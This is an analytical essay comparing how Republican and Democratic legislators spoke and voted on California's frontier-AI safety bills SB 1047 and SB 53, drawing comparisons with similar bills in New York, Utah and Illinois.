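*Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) called SB 1047 "controversial" on the day of the vote, but all five members who spoke in the floor debate were in favour. CalMatters' transcript of the speeches runs to about 1,900 words, or some twelve minutes at an ordinary pace. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists Dixon, Josh Hoover and Jacqui Irwin as answering the roll that day, but none of them spoke on the bill, although all three had questioned AI bills in committee or would do so the next year.

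Steve Bennett, the Ventura Democrat who presented the bill for Wiener, called it "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with", though a lighter bill, SB 53, followed a year later. He said that companies had volunteered to check their models, and that the bill made this a clear duty so that nobody could later claim they had run out of time.

Mathis, a Republican from the Central Valley, spoke next and was much harder on the industry. Judging by this speech alone, a listener would probably have taken him for a Democrat. He wanted "big tech" to play by "some kind of a rule", and said he was sick of hearing that the bill would stop the growth of technology. He complained that AI companies kept their work secret while other parts of the industry shared theirs. His examples of what might go wrong, a power grid and water systems, were close to the ones Wiener and his witnesses had used.

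Jim Wood, a Democrat, admitted that he knew very little about AI and argued from health policy instead. California had passed a law against surprise medical bills after a year of bipartisan work, and Congress had taken another five years to catch up. Federal regulators had known since 2010 that drug companies were paying rivals to delay cheaper generic medicines, but the federal government still had not acted in 2024. Wood concluded that California should go first and correct its mistakes later.

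His examples are good evidence that Congress is slow but weaker evidence that the Assembly knew what to do about AI, because patients had been receiving surprise bills for decades and legislators could see exactly what they were trying to stop.

Rick Chavez Zbur, also a Democrat, read part of the definition of critical harm aloud and said that nobody could wait for Washington. Al Muratsuchi, another Democrat, went further than Wiener had in committee. He said he had taken notice when one of the "godfathers" of AI called it a potential existential threat "to all of humanity". He had also asked one of the groups sponsoring the bill whether the bill would drive developers out of California, but he did not tell the Assembly what the group had replied. He supported the bill because Congress had failed to act.

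Members of both parties raised the possibility of extinction. The best-known mention in committee came from Dixon, a Republican, when she asked Wiener about destroying the human race. She used the idea to ask what regulation could achieve, while Muratsuchi, a Democrat, used it as a reason to regulate.

Nobody had spoken against the bill, so Bennett raised the objections himself in his closing speech. He listed the effect on innovation, an unfair advantage for big technology companies, liability, vague requirements, open-source models, whether to regulate models or their uses, and the case for leaving the issue to Congress. The word "innovation" was spoken only once in the debate, in his phrase "stifle innovation", so a word count would attribute it to a Democrat even though he was describing an objection to the bill.

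Some of his answers were imprecise. He said the bill concerned only what happened while the developer controlled a model, not how other people used it, but this was true only of the shutdown duty.

He also compared AI developers to gun makers, who he thought should have some responsibility for safety even though murder is already illegal. An opponent could have used the same comparison to argue for protecting AI developers, because a 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

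Sixteen members voted no, and none had given a reason on the floor. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists two Republicans, Mathis and Marie Waldron, among the 48 ayes. Republicans held 17 seats at the time, so at most 15 of them voted no, and at least one Democrat did too.

### The Assembly debates SB 53

The Assembly took up SB 53 after 10 p.m. on 12 September 2025. The debate lasted about four minutes, judging by its length of about 600 words in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2025). Again, nobody spoke against the bill.

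Bauer-Kahan presented the bill and said companies had kept their voluntary safety commitments inconsistently, but gave no examples. This was a stronger claim than Wiener had made in committee the day before, when he called the commitments "great". She closed by joking that OpenAI opposed the bill but its own model recommended an aye vote. A chatbot's advice depends a lot on how the question is worded, so the recommendation was not evidence for the bill.

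The other speaker, Patrick Ahrens, supported the bill. He was a Democrat from Silicon Valley who co-chaired the legislature's Technology and Innovation Caucus. He said the worst thing legislators could do would be to "stifle innovation". He twice called the bill "light touch" and said it would protect innovators from "burdensome regulations".

Ahrens used the phrase "burdensome regulations" while praising a technology bill. Earlier in that day's session, Alexandra Macedo, a Republican, had used the same phrase while opposing a bill on algorithms that set prices, because she thought the bill would hurt farmers.

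Republicans spoke on technology bills that day. David Tangipa joined Macedo in opposing the pricing bill. Jeff Gonzalez opposed a study of data centres' effect on electricity customers because his district had 20 percent unemployment and was counting on data centres for jobs. Despite the hour, Heather Hadwick, another Republican, rose to oppose a geothermal energy bill immediately after the vote on SB 53.

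Their silence on SB 53 therefore needs another explanation. A frontier developer has no obvious opponents in a farming district, whereas a data centre or a rule about crop prices affects constituents directly. The bill was also certain to pass, so members who disliked it had little reason to prolong a late-night session.

The presiding officer announced 45 ayes and 7 noes. Members who added their votes afterwards brought the total to 59 to 7, with 14 not voting, according to LegiScan. Republicans held 20 of the 80 seats, so at least 13 of them did not vote against the bill.

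Without the Assembly's debate, New York offers hardly any vocabulary to compare, because only the sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, spoke when the Senate passed the RAISE Act. The one senator who voted no, Jeremy Cooney, was a Democrat like Gounardes.

### Republicans who wanted safety and Democrats who doubted the bills

Wilk gave the clearest Republican statement in favour of SB 1047. He was vice chair of the Senate committee that heard the bill on 23 April 2024, and he ran part of the hearing while the chair was away.

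One legislator had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because the subject seemed over his head. He now saw AI as "potentially very dangerous", so he would rather err on the side of safety than innovation.

Wilk had decided which mistake he would rather make, without concluding that the bill was well drafted or that a catastrophe was likely. Wood, a Democrat, reasoned in much the same way on the Assembly floor four months later, after he too had admitted that he did not understand the technology.

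Other Republicans agreed that AI posed dangers but did not support the bill. At the June 2024 hearing, according to CalMatters, Hoover told Wiener that they would probably agree about AI's "inherent risks". Patterson said something needed to happen. At the July 2025 hearing, Macedo said everyone was "on the same page" about the need to act, but she withheld her vote that day.

Two Republicans from the same farming district took different positions on Wiener's bills a year apart. Mathis denounced the technology companies, while Macedo, who holds the seat Mathis gave up in 2024, praised the industry she had toured.

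Mathis, Waldron and Wilk all supported SB 1047 in their last year in the legislature. They may have felt freer to ignore their party or the business groups. The timing could also be a coincidence, since three people are too few to show a pattern.

Irwin, a Democrat, was the most persistent sceptic in June 2024. She asked about the harm in waiting, the length of the tests and the work of Congress. She also doubted that the state could find enough experts for the Frontier Model Division, the new office that would have issued guidance and received developers' certifications. She knew from her work on cybersecurity how hard such people were to hire. Wiener conceded that the state would have to pay better salaries. Irwin suggested giving the office fewer tasks.

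In July 2025 Irwin, a Democrat, urged Wiener to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition, according to CalMatters. Her questions could easily have come from a Republican. She voted for SB 53 that day but reserved judgment on the final version.

Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047 more openly. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Lofgren and seven other California House Democrats then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a press statement. They made these arguments outside the state legislature, though members there certainly heard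 about them.

The Chamber of Commerce wanted less regulation of AI, while Lofgren wanted lawmakers to worry about different dangers. Several of the Democrats who signed the letter, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley and shared the industry's fear that companies would keep new models out of California. But Wiener, who wrote the bill, represented San Francisco, where several of the largest AI developers have their offices. Having the industry in their districts evidently made politicians pay attention to AI but did not determine which side they took.

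### Where the parties did differ

The parties differed more in their votes than in their speeches. All ten Republican senators voted for SB 53 in May 2025, before Wiener added the safety duties, according to the roll call in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records a 29 to 8 vote on the final text in September. It doesn't list senators' names, but the tally is close to what a party-line vote would produce in a chamber of 30 Democrats and ten Republicans.

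The same ten people had supported the bill four months earlier, so a general dislike of Wiener or of AI laws cannot explain the change. Most or all of them probably objected to the new duties on developers. That would be an ordinary party difference over regulating business and need not involve disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

The questions differed too. In the Assembly privacy committee, Republicans mostly asked Wiener whether the law would work and whether business had agreed to it. In 2024 Patterson wanted to hear from more of the companies. In July 2025 Dixon said she was concerned that companies were not working with Wiener, and asked whether he was rushing, since the European Union had spent several years on its own law. In September her last question was why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them. A lobbyist for Anthropic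 had stood up a few minutes earlier to support the bill, but neither of them mentioned it.

Dixon, a Republican, was also wary of the word "catastrophic," which Bauer-Kahan used freely. In July, Dixon told Wiener that "the catastrophic word is kind of frightening" and asked how anyone would know that transparency could control such a risk.

Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, asked the bill's opponents her hardest questions of June 2024, including the one about European law. The questioning did not split strictly by party, since Irwin questioned both sides and Hoover asked the opponents what a better bill would look like.

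A few phrases came from only one party in these debates. The best candidate is "light touch", though it is more plausibly a phrase of the bills' supporters than of Democrats in general. Four Democrats, Wiener, Bennett, Zbur and Ahrens, used it to praise the bills, and the only Republican who said it, Patterson, was repeating Wiener's phrase to question it. But all four Democrats were trying to pass a bill, and Bennett and Ahrens had probably seen Wiener's arguments in writing. Bauer-Kahan, also a Democrat, declined to use the phrase about SB 1047.

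Two Republicans used nearly the same phrase. Patterson said in June 2024 that "we just don't know what we don't know", and Dixon said much the same in September 2025. No Democrat said it at any of the four hearings. But Patterson and Dixon were each vice chair of the same committee when they spoke, and each was explaining why a bill needed more thought, so their two remarks are not enough to tell whether the phrase reflects their party or their job.

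Wilk and Wood make that explanation harder to dismiss. They felt the same ignorance as Patterson and Dixon but took it as a reason to act rather than to be careful.

The words most likely to be party-coded concern fairness. Wiener and Bauer-Kahan spoke of "democratizing" access to computing power, and Bauer-Kahan said that AI posed risks to "equity". No Republican used either word at the four hearings, and Democrats commonly talk about economic power in these terms on other subjects. But the evidence is only a handful of remarks, almost all of them about CalCompute rather than catastrophic risk. Even in Sacramento, "equity" was not a reliable sign of party, because Macedo, a Republican, asked for "fairness, sustainability, and equity" for farmers when she opposed the pricing bill.

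### Changing the sponsor's party

In California, the effects of party are hard to separate from those of a legislator's role. The sponsor and the committee chairs were Democrats, the vice chairs were Republicans, and a Republican who opposed a bill had no power to stop it. Some of these factors can be separated in debates from other states.

The party roles were reversed in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Fiefia, the bill's Republican sponsor, promised no government pre-approval and no micromanaging of algorithms, and a Democrat moved the bill. Wiener had offered nearly the same assurances for SB 1047, and had also used the word "micromanage" in April 2024. Like Patterson and Irwin in California, some Utah Republicans had reservations. They wanted clearer definitions or more emphasis on parents, but they voted yes. Sponsors of both parties evidently need to calm the same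 fears, so they use similar words.

Legislators from both parties brought up child safety. Fiefia, a Republican, told the story of a child's death. Gounardes, a Democrat, compared the RAISE Act to a child's seat belt in his press statement, and Wiener, also a Democrat, brought up chatbots and suicide in front of Dixon. Fiefia gave the subject far more time because half of his bill was about it.

In Illinois, as in California, Democrats sponsored the bill and held the majority, but the vote came in May 2026, after President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws and the White House had intervened in Utah. Republicans in both chambers still voted for the bill, SB 315, which suggests that national politics had not turned frontier AI bills into a party question in Illinois. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and had only 40 Democrats, so at least 12 Republicans voted yes. The House passed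 it 110 to 0, with at least 32 Republicans in favor.

The sharpest criticism that reporters quoted from an Illinois Republican was John Curran's remark about neighbours serving as auditors. He was objecting to the drafting, not the idea of an audit. He helped repair the bill and ended up co-sponsoring it, which suggests he did not want it to fail.

Party alone does not easily explain the contrast between Illinois and Utah. Republicans in both states had heard from the same president. In Utah, their leaders controlled the calendar, so they could let a bill the White House disliked die without a final vote. In Illinois, Republicans could not have stopped SB 315, so there was less to gain by pressing them. Control of the chamber may better explain what happened to these two bills than anything members said in debate.
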